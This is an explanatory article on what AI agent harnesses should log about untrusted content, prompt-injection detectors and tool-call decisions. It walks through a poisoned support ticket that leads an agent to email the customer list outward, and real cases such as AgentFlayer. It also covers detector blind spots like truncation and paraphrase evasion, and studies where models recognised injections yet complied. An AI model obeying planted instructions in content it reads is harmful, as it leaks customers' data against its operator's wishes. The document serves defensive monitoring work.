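# What to log about untrusted content and tool decisions in AI agents

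## How does text an agent reads turn into an action, and where can it be recorded?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and read their results in a loop. The tools might search the web, look up a customer or send an email. Much of what they return is untrusted content, meaning text or other data that someone other than the agent's operator or its authorised user could have written. Anyone who can publish a web page or open a support ticket can therefore give the model text to read, and that text may include instructions. Security logging for agents means recording what outside content an agent read, whether that content looked like an attack, and what happened to each action the model then proposed.

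Mascellino (2026) reported in October, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

### The agent loop

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs the model's tool calls and can record both. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in detail. Most of that harness's steps also apply to agents that do other work.

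The harness first assembles a list containing the operator's instructions, definitions of the available tools, details of the working environment, and the user's request. Each message has a role that indicates its intended priority, from system (highest) through developer and user to assistant (lowest). A server converts the list into a sequence of tokens, which are integers that represent fragments of text, and the model continues the sequence. The output is either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The model does not run anything itself. In Codex, a tool call is a record containing the function's name, its arguments and an identifier.

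A tool call can be checked after the model requests it and before it runs. A tool policy is the set of rules, outside the model, that decides whether the call may run. Some policies refer doubtful cases to a person. Restrictions do not always cover every tool. For example, Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox that limits which files and network connections a command can reach, but the sandbox does not cover third-party tools, which must enforce their own limits.

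If the call is allowed, the harness runs it, appends the output to the input under the same identifier, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens.

Each new input in Codex normally contains all of the previous one, so text that entered at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, and a harmful call may come many steps after the text that caused it. When the input nears the model's limit, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the list with a shorter one, which includes an encrypted item that the harness can't read. The harness therefore has to log content as it arrives to keep a dependable record of it.

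### A poisoned support ticket

In an invented example, a company runs a support agent with three tools: `read_ticket`, `search_crm` (which searches the customer database), and `send_email`. In session s-41, an employee asks the agent to deal with ticket c-7. The model proposes a `read_ticket` call, and the harness runs it and adds the ticket's 2,300 characters to the model's input. The ticket's author has hidden an instruction in those characters to email the customer list to an address outside the company. The model then proposes a `send_email` call that would send the list to that address.

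Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack that made a real product behave in much this way. The target was a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The replica acted on any email that reached its inbox. The researchers first got it to reveal the names of its data sources and tools. They then emailed it instructions to fetch customer records from Salesforce and send them to the attacker, and it did so without anyone clicking anything. Zenity reported the flaw in February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix in April. The fix seemed to rely mainly on a classifier that filters such messages, and Zenity Labs expects other wordings to get past it.

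Instructions can reach an agent through a web form as well as an email. According to CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), the two companies have patched flaws that could let text typed into a form make an agent email customer data to an outsider. One of the forms, a public sales enquiry form, accepted arbitrary text.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

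The ticket in s-41 carries an indirect prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted in content an agent reads and meant to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent. OpenClaw is an agent that people reach by chat message, and its documentation page *Prompt injection* warns operators that search results, attachments and pasted logs can all carry instructions, even if only the owner can message the agent. The page also tells operators to treat incoming mail as untrusted even when their own systems deliver it, because a stranger may have written it.

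*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to developers of these applications putting their own instructions and other people's data in a single natural-language context, where no reliable mechanism keeps the two distinct.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data and the database executes it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database cannot interpret the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent defence. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing inherent in that process treats some of them as commands and the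 rest as data. In the post's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it for interview. The model may act on that line even though the recruiter considers the CV to be data.

Developers train models to respect the roles in the harness's list, but the boundary between those roles is soft. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) explains that text from sources with different levels of trust ends up in one token sequence, all processed by the same layers of the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds rather than from its role label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

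Most planted instructions may still fail against a good model. OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are no longer the newest, and the scoring was strict, since an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The same page cites success rates above 80% for human attackers who adapt to the defence they face. An operator should therefore expect many injections to fail and an occasional one to succeed, and needs records that show which ones succeeded.

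That is hard because an injection can be present without the model recognising it, and the model can recognise it and comply anyway. Gupta and Tembey treat presence, recognition and success separately. They ran 2,000 injected prompts on each of two open-weight models, using a set strengthened with attacks adapted to each model; 800 succeeded on one and 569 on the other. They also report an earlier experiment by Dong and colleagues on a smaller model. In 47.0% of the 634 turns that contained an injection and were flagged by a probe of the model's internal state, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A detector's alarm is therefore poor evidence that an attack worked, and a model's remark that a text looks suspicious is poor evidence that the attack failed.

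### Events, spans and traces

Programmers have standard terms for these records. An event is one timestamped record with named fields, and an ordered series of events is an event stream. A span records the start and end of one operation. A trace links the spans that belong to one task. Attributes are the key-value pairs on a span or an event, such as the name of the tool.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source, vendor-neutral framework for generating, collecting and exporting traces, metrics and logs. It also defines standard names for common kinds of data and leaves storage and display to other tools.

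In s-41, the agent's whole turn could be recorded as one span, with a smaller span inside it for each model query and tool call. All the spans would share a trace identifier, and each inner span would also carry its parent's identifier so that software can rebuild the nesting later. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which has the status "Development", already provides operation names for invoking an agent and executing a tool, and a field for the conversation's identifier.

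OpenTelemetry's *Traces* recommends recording a fact as an event when the time it happened is meaningful, and as an attribute otherwise. For security, the time nearly always matters. For example, an investigator has to establish that ticket c-7 was in the input before the model proposed the email, and a summary attached to the finished session would not show that order.

Spans also have a status, and its default value means only that the operation completed without an error. If the email in s-41 went out, its span would show no error, because the mail tool correctly carried out the harness's call. Ordinary error monitoring can therefore miss this attack, which doesn't require any software to fail.

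### What an application log leaves out

If the company keeps only the usual application logs, the mail service might record the time, sending account, recipient and message size. An employee who asked the agent to send a price list to a new customer would leave an entry with the same fields. Neither entry can be traced back to a ticket, because the mail service received only the finished request.

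In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report this gap in agents run by their monitoring company, Datadog. Application logs might capture the final API call (the request to the outside service) without the prompt, retrieved content or tool result that led to it. Datadog sells a product to fill the gap, which is a reason for some care, but the observation follows from how the agent loop works. They also report that agents often borrow a developer's credentials or share a service account, so a log can show that an engineer's token opened customer data without showing whether the engineer or the agent made the request.

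The agent's final message to the user is no better as evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, points out that even a correct answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. The support agent could mail out the customer list and then give the employee a good reply to ticket c-7.

### Three points on the loop

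The harness can close much of this gap, since it handles the ticket on its way in and the tool call on its way out. Laid out step by step, with a detector that scans new content before the model reads it, the relevant part of s-41 runs as follows:

```
model proposes read_ticket for c-7
tool policy decides                    <- EVENT: tool call decided
read_ticket runs
2,300 characters come back             <- EVENT: content enters
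detector scans them                    <- EVENT: detector looks
harness queries the model again
model proposes send_email
tool policy decides                    <- EVENT: tool call decided
```

The decision event appears twice because reading is also a tool call. The log should also include decisions to deny a tool call. David C observes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can expose an attack early.

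The harness records the model's input and output, but no event records what happens inside the model between the ticket and the proposed email. Wang and colleagues separate what happened in a run from what influenced the outcome, and events at these three points establish only what happened. We can still only infer that c-7 caused the email, though the inference is strong if the ticket contains the email's intended address.

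The logged events have to cover everything the harness executes, including commands the model never proposed. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious add-on for the coding agent Claude Code, which Datadog's researchers reproduced in a controlled test. The add-on contained commands that ran while the software was still preparing its text for the model, and they sent a login token to the attacker. The model then refused to run the add-on, but the token had already been sent. A log of only the model's inputs and outputs would have shown a successful refusal.

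An investigator who opens the records of s-41 some weeks later would bring questions such as these:

| Event | Questions about s-41 |
|---|---|
| Content enters | Which outside items were in the input when the model proposed the email? Which tool brought each one in, and who could have written it? |
| Detector looks | Did a detector scan c-7 at all, and did it finish before the model read the ticket? Which detector was it, and what was its output? |
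| Tool call decided | What did the model propose, and to which recipient? Who or what allowed or refused it, under which rule, and was that rule in force or only on trial? Did the call run? |

Some questions can only be answered by combining several events. An investigator may need to know whether `search_crm` returned customer records earlier in the session, giving the agent a list to send, and whether that list left the company. Levine and colleagues built an alert that fires when a session contains both a prompt flagged for attempted data theft and sensitive tool output. They treat the alert only as a lead, and proof requires another event showing that a response exposed the data or that a later action sent it to an unauthorised destination. The investigator will also want to know which other sessions read ticket c-7, because the instruction stays in the ticket after s-41 ends and the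 next agent to open it will read the same 2,300 characters.

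## What should be recorded when an agent reads outside content?

To find the other sessions that read ticket c-7, the company needs a record of every read. The harness can write one, a content-read event, when a tool returns text and before that text joins the model's input. Besides a timestamp, the event for c-7 could hold these fields:

| Field | Value for c-7 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
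| Session and step | s-41, step 1 | When did the text enter, and which later actions could it have affected? |
| Producing tool call | `read_ticket`, call t-1 | What brought the text in? |
| Kind of source | support ticket | Through what sort of channel did it come? |
| Origin | public web form, unverified author | Who could have written it? |
| Trust label | untrusted | How far does the operator trust that source? |
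| Label rule | external-ticket, version 3 | Why did the text get that label? |
| Fingerprint | keyed hash `9f2c…` | Which other sessions read the same text? |
| Size | 2,300 characters | How much text came in? |
| Transformations | HTML converted to plain text | Did the model read what the author wrote? |
| Outcome | passed to the model | Did the text reach the model, or did something hold it back? |

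In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose a similar record for tool output. It contains a source, labels and a hash for each segment of text, plus the tool call that produced the segment. They want the harness to write the record because the model may misreport what it read.

The origin has to come from the harness's own record of the call, never from the content, because a stranger can type "verified by IT" into a ticket. Shah and Kathrotia cite a replay of recorded agent runs in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The check relied on statements inside the tool output, and matching each result to a call the harness had issued fixed the flaw.

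The fingerprint is a keyed hash, a fixed-length value computed from the text with a secret key. Every session that reads the same 2,300 characters gets the same value, and editing the ticket changes it. The harness should compute the hash from the text as it arrived, because two agents may clean up the same ticket differently.

Some of that cleaning is a security measure. OpenClaw puts boundary markers around external content and adds a line labeling its source as external. It also deletes strings that some self-hosted model servers would interpret as the start of a new message, because a web page could use them to forge a message from the system or the assistant. Each event should record how many of these strings were deleted, since an ordinary support ticket is unlikely to contain any. It should also record whether the marking was on, because some OpenClaw settings bypass it.

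The outcome field covers text that the model never saw. GitHub offers a filter for agents working in code repositories that removes items below a chosen trust level before the model receives them. The filter logs each removal as an event with the server, the tool, the author's login and relationship to the repository, the item's trust tags and a reason. The agent just gets a shorter list, so without that event a developer could not tell why it had overlooked an issue. Items that pass the filter need events too, because they matter more when someone investigates an attack.

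### Who assigns the trust label

A trust label is a value from a short fixed list, and ordinary code can assign it from facts about the source. GitHub's list runs from merged (most trusted) through approved, unapproved and none to blocked. The software first derives a base level from the author's relationship to the repository, whether the content has been merged, and whether the repository is private. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

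1. If the author is on the blocked list, the level is blocked.
2. If a maintainer has attached a refusal tag, the level is none.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level is at least approved.
4. If a maintainer has attached an approval tag, the level is at least approved.
5. Otherwise the base level stands.

None of these rules depends on the content's wording. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that attackers learn to rephrase a payload or split it across fields, so defenders who filter by wording must keep updating their filters indefinitely. The log should therefore record a detector's assessment of the text as a separate event.

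The label can also come from the tool. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a tool can label each item it returns, or its developer can declare one label for all its output. Otherwise, the framework uses the labels of the tool's inputs or a default, which for unlabelled tool output is untrusted and public. This default is cautious about trust but not about confidentiality, since customer records from an unlabelled `search_crm` tool would be labelled public. The label-rule field should therefore record whether a label came from the item, the tool or the default.

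Outside servers can send labels too. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental scheme that puts them in the metadata of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. GitHub's MCP server can use it to label files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. A dishonest server could label its own output as trusted, so the logged event should record who assigned the label.

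If a harness mislabels outside content on entry, later safeguards that rely on the label can fail. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested prompt injection on a live OpenClaw installation with five models. OpenClaw gave messages from any member of a group chat the role "user", the same role it gave its owner's requests, while tool output had a separate role. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against all five models, even when the attacker's account had never been paired with the agent. Email attacks succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time. The group-chat and email attacks were worded differently, so the role may not explain the whole gap, but the identical result across models suggests that the cause lies more in the harness than in any model. If the harness logs each text's role next to its trust label, a search for untrusted text with the role "user" would reveal this mistake.

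### Four hard cases

An attacker with one stolen account can plant an instruction in an internal wiki, even though staff might consider the wiki trusted. GitHub's rule, which counts everything in a private repository as approved, would also treat it as trusted. GitHub Next concedes that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, their comments still get the approved level. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) offers a more precise label: the set of people who could have written the item. If A, B and C can edit one page and B, C and D can edit another, a summary of both carries the label {A, B, C, D}. A log can shorten such a set to a category like "all staff". The company could then let wiki text influence a reply to a colleague but not an export of customer data.

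An email from a known customer may quote a stranger. Costa and colleagues label each field of a structured result separately, so the sender's address and the body can have different labels, but a quotation within the body is plain text with no label of its own. Zhao and colleagues' attack emails included invented approval trails and messages made to look like ongoing correspondence, so quotation marks and "forwarded by" lines are poor evidence of who wrote what. The safe choice is to label the whole body according to its least trusted possible author, and to record separately that the sender was known.

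The model also reads tool descriptions, though no tool call returns them. Costa and colleagues assume that these descriptions are trusted. That is reasonable for `read_ticket`, which the company wrote, but less reasonable for a tool on someone else's server, because the server's owner can change the description at any time. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness hashes tool definitions whenever it assembles the model's input. The company could label a description trusted once an employee has reviewed it, and have the label revert to untrusted when the hash changes.

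Text inside an image escapes filters that only read text. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which, in most trials, agents clicked on pop-ups that a person would ignore. Software can extract the words from a screenshot, but it can't determine from the pixels who wrote them. The harness has to match each region of the screenshot to the web page's structure or to window information, or label the entire screen untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia would log the regions found in the screenshot, along with a hash of the screenshot.

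### The least-trusted rule

Labels are of little use if they are lost when the model rewrites the text. Information-flow control, an older field of computer security, attaches labels to data, carries them along as programs combine the data, and checks them before any sensitive action. Much of its recent use in agents builds on two systems from 2025, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues) and FIDES (Costa and colleagues). CaMeL associates permissions with each agent or tool, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), while FIDES labels every input.

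The basic rule is that a derived item takes the least trusted label among its inputs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write T for trusted and U for untrusted, and order them T ⊑ U. If the model produces z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔, the join, picks whichever label is higher in the order. So T ⊔ T = T, and any combination that includes U is U. Nobody can yet track which words of the input shaped which words of the output, so a cautious harness counts everything in the model's input as an input to whatever the model writes next.

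A second label can track confidentiality in the same way, except that there the most secret input wins. If `search_crm` returned customer records in s-41 before the model proposed its email, the two labels would have changed like this:

| Item added to the model's input | Its own labels | Labels of the whole input afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions and employee's request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
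| Ticket c-7 | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| Customer records | trusted, private | untrusted, private |

The combination in the last row is dangerous because a model that can send email now has both a stranger's text and the company's secrets in its context. Microsoft describes a policy that stops an agent in this state from posting to a public channel. The same policy would apply to the `send_email` call to an outside address.

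*APPA* (2026) states formally that combined content takes the minimum trust of its parts, so the label of a whole run can only fall. This becomes a problem if the employee next asks the agent to send a price list to a new customer, because that harmless email will carry the same labels as the malicious one.

Long sessions quickly lose the trusted label. Suppose, for illustration, that one item in twenty is untrusted and that items arrive independently. The chance that a session is still trusted after n reads is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% after 20 reads and 0.6% after 100. A support agent loses the label on the first ticket it reads. If the tool policy enforces the labels, the agent's work stops too. Kolluri and colleagues report that such defences cut task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection.

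### Summaries, memories and sub-agents

A summary of c-7 is untrusted under this rule, however harmless it looks. *SPA* (2026) applies the rule even to an isolated model with no tools, so that an attacker cannot use its summaries to "launder" text into more trusted text. OpenClaw recommends having a restricted reader agent summarise untrusted content before the main agent sees it. The restrictions limit what the reader agent can be tricked into doing, but its summary should keep the untrusted label. A summary made when the harness compacts a conversation should also keep the label, and Shah and Kathrotia note that one untrusted observation then marks the entire summary as untrusted.

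Untrusted content saved to memory can affect later sessions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved its instructions to memory, and recalled them later on other websites. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry, and points out that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run. *Kairos* (2026) is stricter and gives anything the agent writes the merged labels of everything it read beforehand.

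*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens without such labels. The study used pairs of conversation histories containing the same claim. In one history the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise its later use, such as a third party's report. Seven memory-writing methods, each run with seven models, turned the histories into stored memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories lost this distinction, so that a third party's report became a plain fact about the user. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims.

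Agents given memories without their source barely distinguished authorised cases from unauthorised ones. They took the forbidden action in 50.3% of unauthorised cases and the required action in 49.4% of authorised ones. Stating the source in the memory's text only reduced the forbidden rate to 40.5%. A separate label with the correct value reduced it to 5.8%, or to 2.7% when the text also named the source. Naming the source in the text is therefore a weak substitute for recording it in a separate field.

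If the company's harness saved notes between sessions, a note based on c-7 would need an event like this:

```
event          memory write
session        s-41
entry          m-2
derived from   c-7
writer         agent
trust label    untrusted
label rule     least trusted input
fingerprint    keyed hash 41be…
```

When a later session loads m-2, the harness would write a content-read event with "memory" as the kind of source and m-2 as the origin. An investigator could then follow the links from an email sent weeks later back to the ticket.

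When an agent gives part of a task to a sub-agent, the log needs the same links in both directions. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent can read untrusted data and return a labelled message that the outer agent may forward without opening. The outer agent's label rises only if it opens the message. The log therefore needs one event for the message's arrival and another if the outer agent opens it.

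### Keeping the labels informative

To stop one ticket from tainting a whole session, CaMeL and FIDES put untrusted results into variables. The main model receives only a variable name in place of the ticket and can pass that name to other tools, while a separate model without tools reads the text. Kolluri and colleagues explain that in CaMeL the plan cannot depend on what tools return. In FIDES the main model may open a variable, and the model's input then takes on the variable's label. For these systems, the outcome field needs a third value to mark text held in a variable.

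Variables also allow each argument of a tool call to be labeled separately. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool whose recipient must come from trusted input, while the message may draw on a web search. The same policy on `send_email` would let the agent quote a ticket in a reply but block sending to an address that came from the ticket. The separate model can also be restricted to a yes-or-no answer. That answer is still untrusted, but a policy may reasonably accept it because it carries only one bit.

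With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed more tasks than a simpler agent under the same policies, 8% more when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, FIDES's added mechanisms reduced the share of tasks completed by 6.3%. Microsoft lists two other drawbacks of hiding text this way: it requires a second model call, and the agent works from summaries.

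The agent can also ask a person to endorse a piece of content. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with a list of ten jobs, each needing a sensitive tool. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten jobs without asking for ten separate approvals. Their agent, which chooses between asking for endorsement and asking for approval, needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES. But a person might endorse c-7 without noticing the hidden instruction, so the log should record the endorsement as a new event that names the person and leaves the original label in place.

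Finer labels are harder to apply inside the model's input. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately, tracking the source of each claim, or replacing old tool output with placeholders. Costa and colleagues mention a method that estimates which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone, which takes extra computation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that choosing what to label separately is an open challenge.

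Tracking can be more exact outside the model. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a command shell for agents that tracks the files and network responses each command actually reads, not all those it could have read. It stores labels with the files, so the labels persist across sessions. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on a set of command-line tasks. Its task completion rates were also lower, by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively.

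The strongest evidence for labelling items individually comes from Zhan and colleagues, who tested giving every memory the least permissive label of any source in the conversation it came from. This kept forbidden actions to 5.1%, about the same as with accurate labels for each memory, but agents completed only 5.1% of the authorised tasks, compared with 53.9% with accurate labels. Five of the seven models completed none.

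Zhan and colleagues used a model to help produce those labels. The model picked the message that best supported each memory, and a fixed rule turned that message's role into a label. Across 350 test pairs, forbidden actions fell from 59 to none and completed tasks rose from 139 to 140. Shah and Kathrotia warn that such a model is itself open to prompt injection because it reads untrusted text. The log should show whether a rule or a model chose each label.

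If the harness logs each item's own label and a list of the items behind every output, it doesn't have to choose a rule for merging labels, as enforcement does, and an investigator can apply any rule later. If it logs only the merged label, nobody can recover the individual labels. In s-41, the list would show that c-7 and the customer records were both in the input when the model proposed the email, while the merged label would show only "untrusted, private". A link on this list means that the ticket could have contributed to the email. Wang and colleagues call such links "candidate" links to distinguish them from established support.

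### Eight audit points and their cost

Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write a record at eight points, including when the agent reads outside content. They call these points transfers because the harness moves information at each one, either between the model's input, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world, or to another agent. They call a check deterministic if it needs no model call.

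| Transfer | What the harness records | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (tool output enters the input) | Source, labels and hash of each segment; producing call; screenshot hash and regions | Deterministic |
| Context assembly (loading rule files, tool definitions and memories) | Hashes of each; which rules have a matching control; which memories it admitted | Deterministic |
| Compaction | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped; pointer to the full transcript and its hash | Deterministic for identifiers; a model, then a fixed rule, for constraints |
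| Memory write | Source segments, hashes and labels; authority label; result of any verification; writer | Deterministic for provenance; a model for the authority label |
| Consolidation (merging memories) | Source segments; authority label; replaced or revoked entries | Deterministic for lineage and revocation; a model for the authority label |
| Action | Tool and arguments; labels and lineage of inputs; approval, permission, number of executions and time | Deterministic for policy; a model for predicting effects |
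| Rollback (returning to an earlier state) | Identifiers of the restored files, transcript, memory and model-server cache; effects already committed | Deterministic |
| Delegation (to a sub-agent) | Task, inputs, labels and permissions passed; result and labels returned | Deterministic |

Whether a stored memory is true is a separate question, which Shah and Kathrotia consider open unless there is a test for it. Such tests often exist for code but rarely for office work.

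They tested a version of this scheme on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a deliberately introduced fault. With the full records, they could trace the fault to the exact step in 98.3% of the faulty runs. When they removed the fields linking each output to its inputs, that fell to 48.3%, the largest drop from removing any group of fields. They had designed the records with these kinds of fault in mind, so the results probably overstate how well the scheme works, and they have not tested it on live systems yet. The size of the drop still suggests that logging these links should be a priority.

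Writing the records took little time and storage. Seven of the eight kinds took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds each, and compaction took 82 because the harness had to compare identifiers before and after. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte.

Model-based checks, screenshots and memory add the larger burdens. Each model-based check adds a model call, and Shah and Kathrotia say nobody has measured how much overhead checking user constraints adds or how many real failures it catches. Screenshots can bring the log of a thousand-transfer run to hundreds of megabytes or more, and the harness cannot fetch them again once the screen has changed. Shah and Kathrotia would also keep any conversation turn that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists, so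 if m-2 lasted two years, the company would have to keep the text of c-7 for two years.

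## How should a suspected prompt injection be recorded?

The content-read event for ticket c-7 records where the text came from, but not whether it looked like an attack. An operator can check for that with a detector, usually a small classifier that scores each tool result. In s-41, the company's detector scores c-7 at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company raises an alert only at 0.80 or above, so the ticket enters the model's input without one, and the model then proposes the email.

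### Detection, judgement and action

A log entry such as "injection blocked" merges the detector's output, a judgement that an attack took place, and the action the harness took. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a simulated banking task in which a detector called PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a harmless tool result that only confirmed a password update. A harness that drops flagged text would have stopped the task, and a merged log entry would have recorded a prevented attack.

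Judging that an attack took place requires evidence from outside the scanned text. In their live tests, Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the planted text affected the run and the attacker's goal was achieved. They used a language model to judge each run and, where the goal had a concrete side effect, also checked the outgoing email, transaction records or changed settings. A judgement about s-41 should record these two conditions separately. If the tool policy blocks the email, the ticket has still affected the run, but the attacker's goal has not been achieved.

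The record should also state the criterion used to make the judgement. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) points out that the AgentDojo benchmark counts a denial-of-service attack as successful whenever the agent fails to complete the user's task. An agent that failed for a reason unrelated to the attack would also meet that criterion.

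A detector scores content during the session, but an analyst might not judge it for weeks. The analyst's judgement should therefore be logged as a new event that refers to the detector's event and leaves it unchanged. If the analyst overwrote the score, the company could no longer measure how often its detector is wrong.

### The signal event

An injection signal is the recorded output of a detector that looked for prompt injection. For c-7, it could look like this (the field names are illustrative, though OpenTelemetry has draft fields for such findings):

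```
event          injection signal
signal         i-1
session        s-41, step 1
content        c-7, keyed hash 9f2c…
scanned        all 2,300 characters, as plain text
detector       ticket-scan, version 2.4
status         completed
category       instruction addressed to the agent
score          0.62
threshold      0.80
result         below threshold
severity       high
action         none
```

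The record should include the detector's threshold and exact version alongside the score. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same detector five times with different random seeds and tuned the threshold each time. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five detectors performed almost equally well. A score of 0.62 would have triggered an alert with some of them but not others. False alarm rates can also differ greatly between versions. In Liu's tests, Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of harmless tool results from AgentDojo, while the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.6%.

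The "scanned" field is there because most of the detectors Liu tested cut off long text, and several read only 512 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, a 512-token detector would miss about the last 250 characters of c-7, where an attacker could put the instruction. The form of the text also affects the result. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool results and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught almost the same share of attacks.

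Severity measures how much harm an attack could do, so it should not depend on the score. Ordinary code can set it based on which tools the agent has. Here it is high because the agent can both search customer records and send email. The action field records only what the harness did with the text in response to this scan, such as adding a warning or withholding the ticket. The later decision about `send_email` has its own record.

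### Clean, unscanned and failed

A score of zero, a missing score and a false flag can all look like good news. If the company's detector goes down for an hour and the harness records each failure as a score of zero, that hour will look unusually safe. The status field prevents this by having a separate value for each case:

| Status | Meaning | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The detector read all the text | Score and result, including "nothing found" |
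| Partial | The detector read only some of the text | Which part it read |
| Degraded | A weaker method replaced the usual one | Which method produced the score |
| Failed | A scan started but gave no result | Timeout or error type |
| Not scanned | No scan started | Reason, such as an excluded agent or file type |

A log can easily fail to show that a scanner ran without its language model. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for OpenClaw agents. Its scanner applies fixed rules and then, in some cases, consults a language model. If the model is unavailable, the scanner falls back on the rules. In one test run without a working model, it classified 15 of 30 texts correctly, the same number as the rules alone. With simulated model verdicts, it classified 26 correctly. The two runs would have looked the same in a log that recorded only "scan completed", so Li's test software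 also records whether a live model took part, which model it was, and its time limit for answering.

The harness should write a signal event for every read, including clean ones. At the average record size that Shah and Kathrotia measured, a million signals would take up about half a gigabyte.

### What Box and Microsoft record

Box, which sells cloud file storage, already gives customers an event of this kind. Box's *AI Security Detection Events* includes an example with these fields:

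| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `created_by`, `created_at` | user 1234, 1 January 2026 | User and time |
| `event_type` | `AI_SECURITY_DETECTION` | Kind of event |
| `session_id` | null | Session, blank here |
| `agent_id` | `box-ai-agent` | Agent that processed the request |
| `items` | null | Always null |
| `detector_type` | `PROMPT_INJECTION` | The only type defined so far |
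| `scan_source_type` | `PROMPT` | The scan covered the user's input |
| `confidence_level` | `MEDIUM` | Low, medium or high |
| `action` | `ALLOW` | Box's response to the detection |

Box's documentation defines only one action, `LOG_ONLY`, which means Box recorded the detection and let the request proceed. Its example uses `ALLOW` instead, so software that accepts only defined values would reject the example.

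The event has no numerical score, threshold, detector version or severity, and it does not identify the scanned text. If the support agent's log used this format, an investigator would learn who was using the agent and when, but not that ticket c-7 was the problem. The documentation is also unclear about indirect injection, because it says the event covers "input or retrieved content" but defines the source field only for the user's input.

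Box writes an event only when it detects something, and it says it does not scan its legacy agents or its Shield Pro agents. A missing event could therefore mean that a scan found nothing, failed, or never ran. Box does record low-confidence detections, which many alerting systems would discard.

Microsoft documents two true-or-false flags in the audit records of its Copilot assistants. `JailbreakDetected` applies to a user's message and records whether an attempt to get the model past its restrictions was detected. `XPIADetected` applies to a file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed, and records whether a "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection, was detected. The second flag is stored with the resource's identifier, so an investigator can go straight to the suspect resource, which Box's event doesn't allow. Separate fields record whether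 a policy blocked or restricted access and whether Copilot's action succeeded.

Microsoft lists no score, threshold or detector version for either flag. If a detector behind such a flag used a threshold of 0.80, the flag would be false whether c-7 scored 0.62 or 0.01. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* gives a formal schema for the same records but omits both flags, so a company that builds its log import from that schema could lose them.

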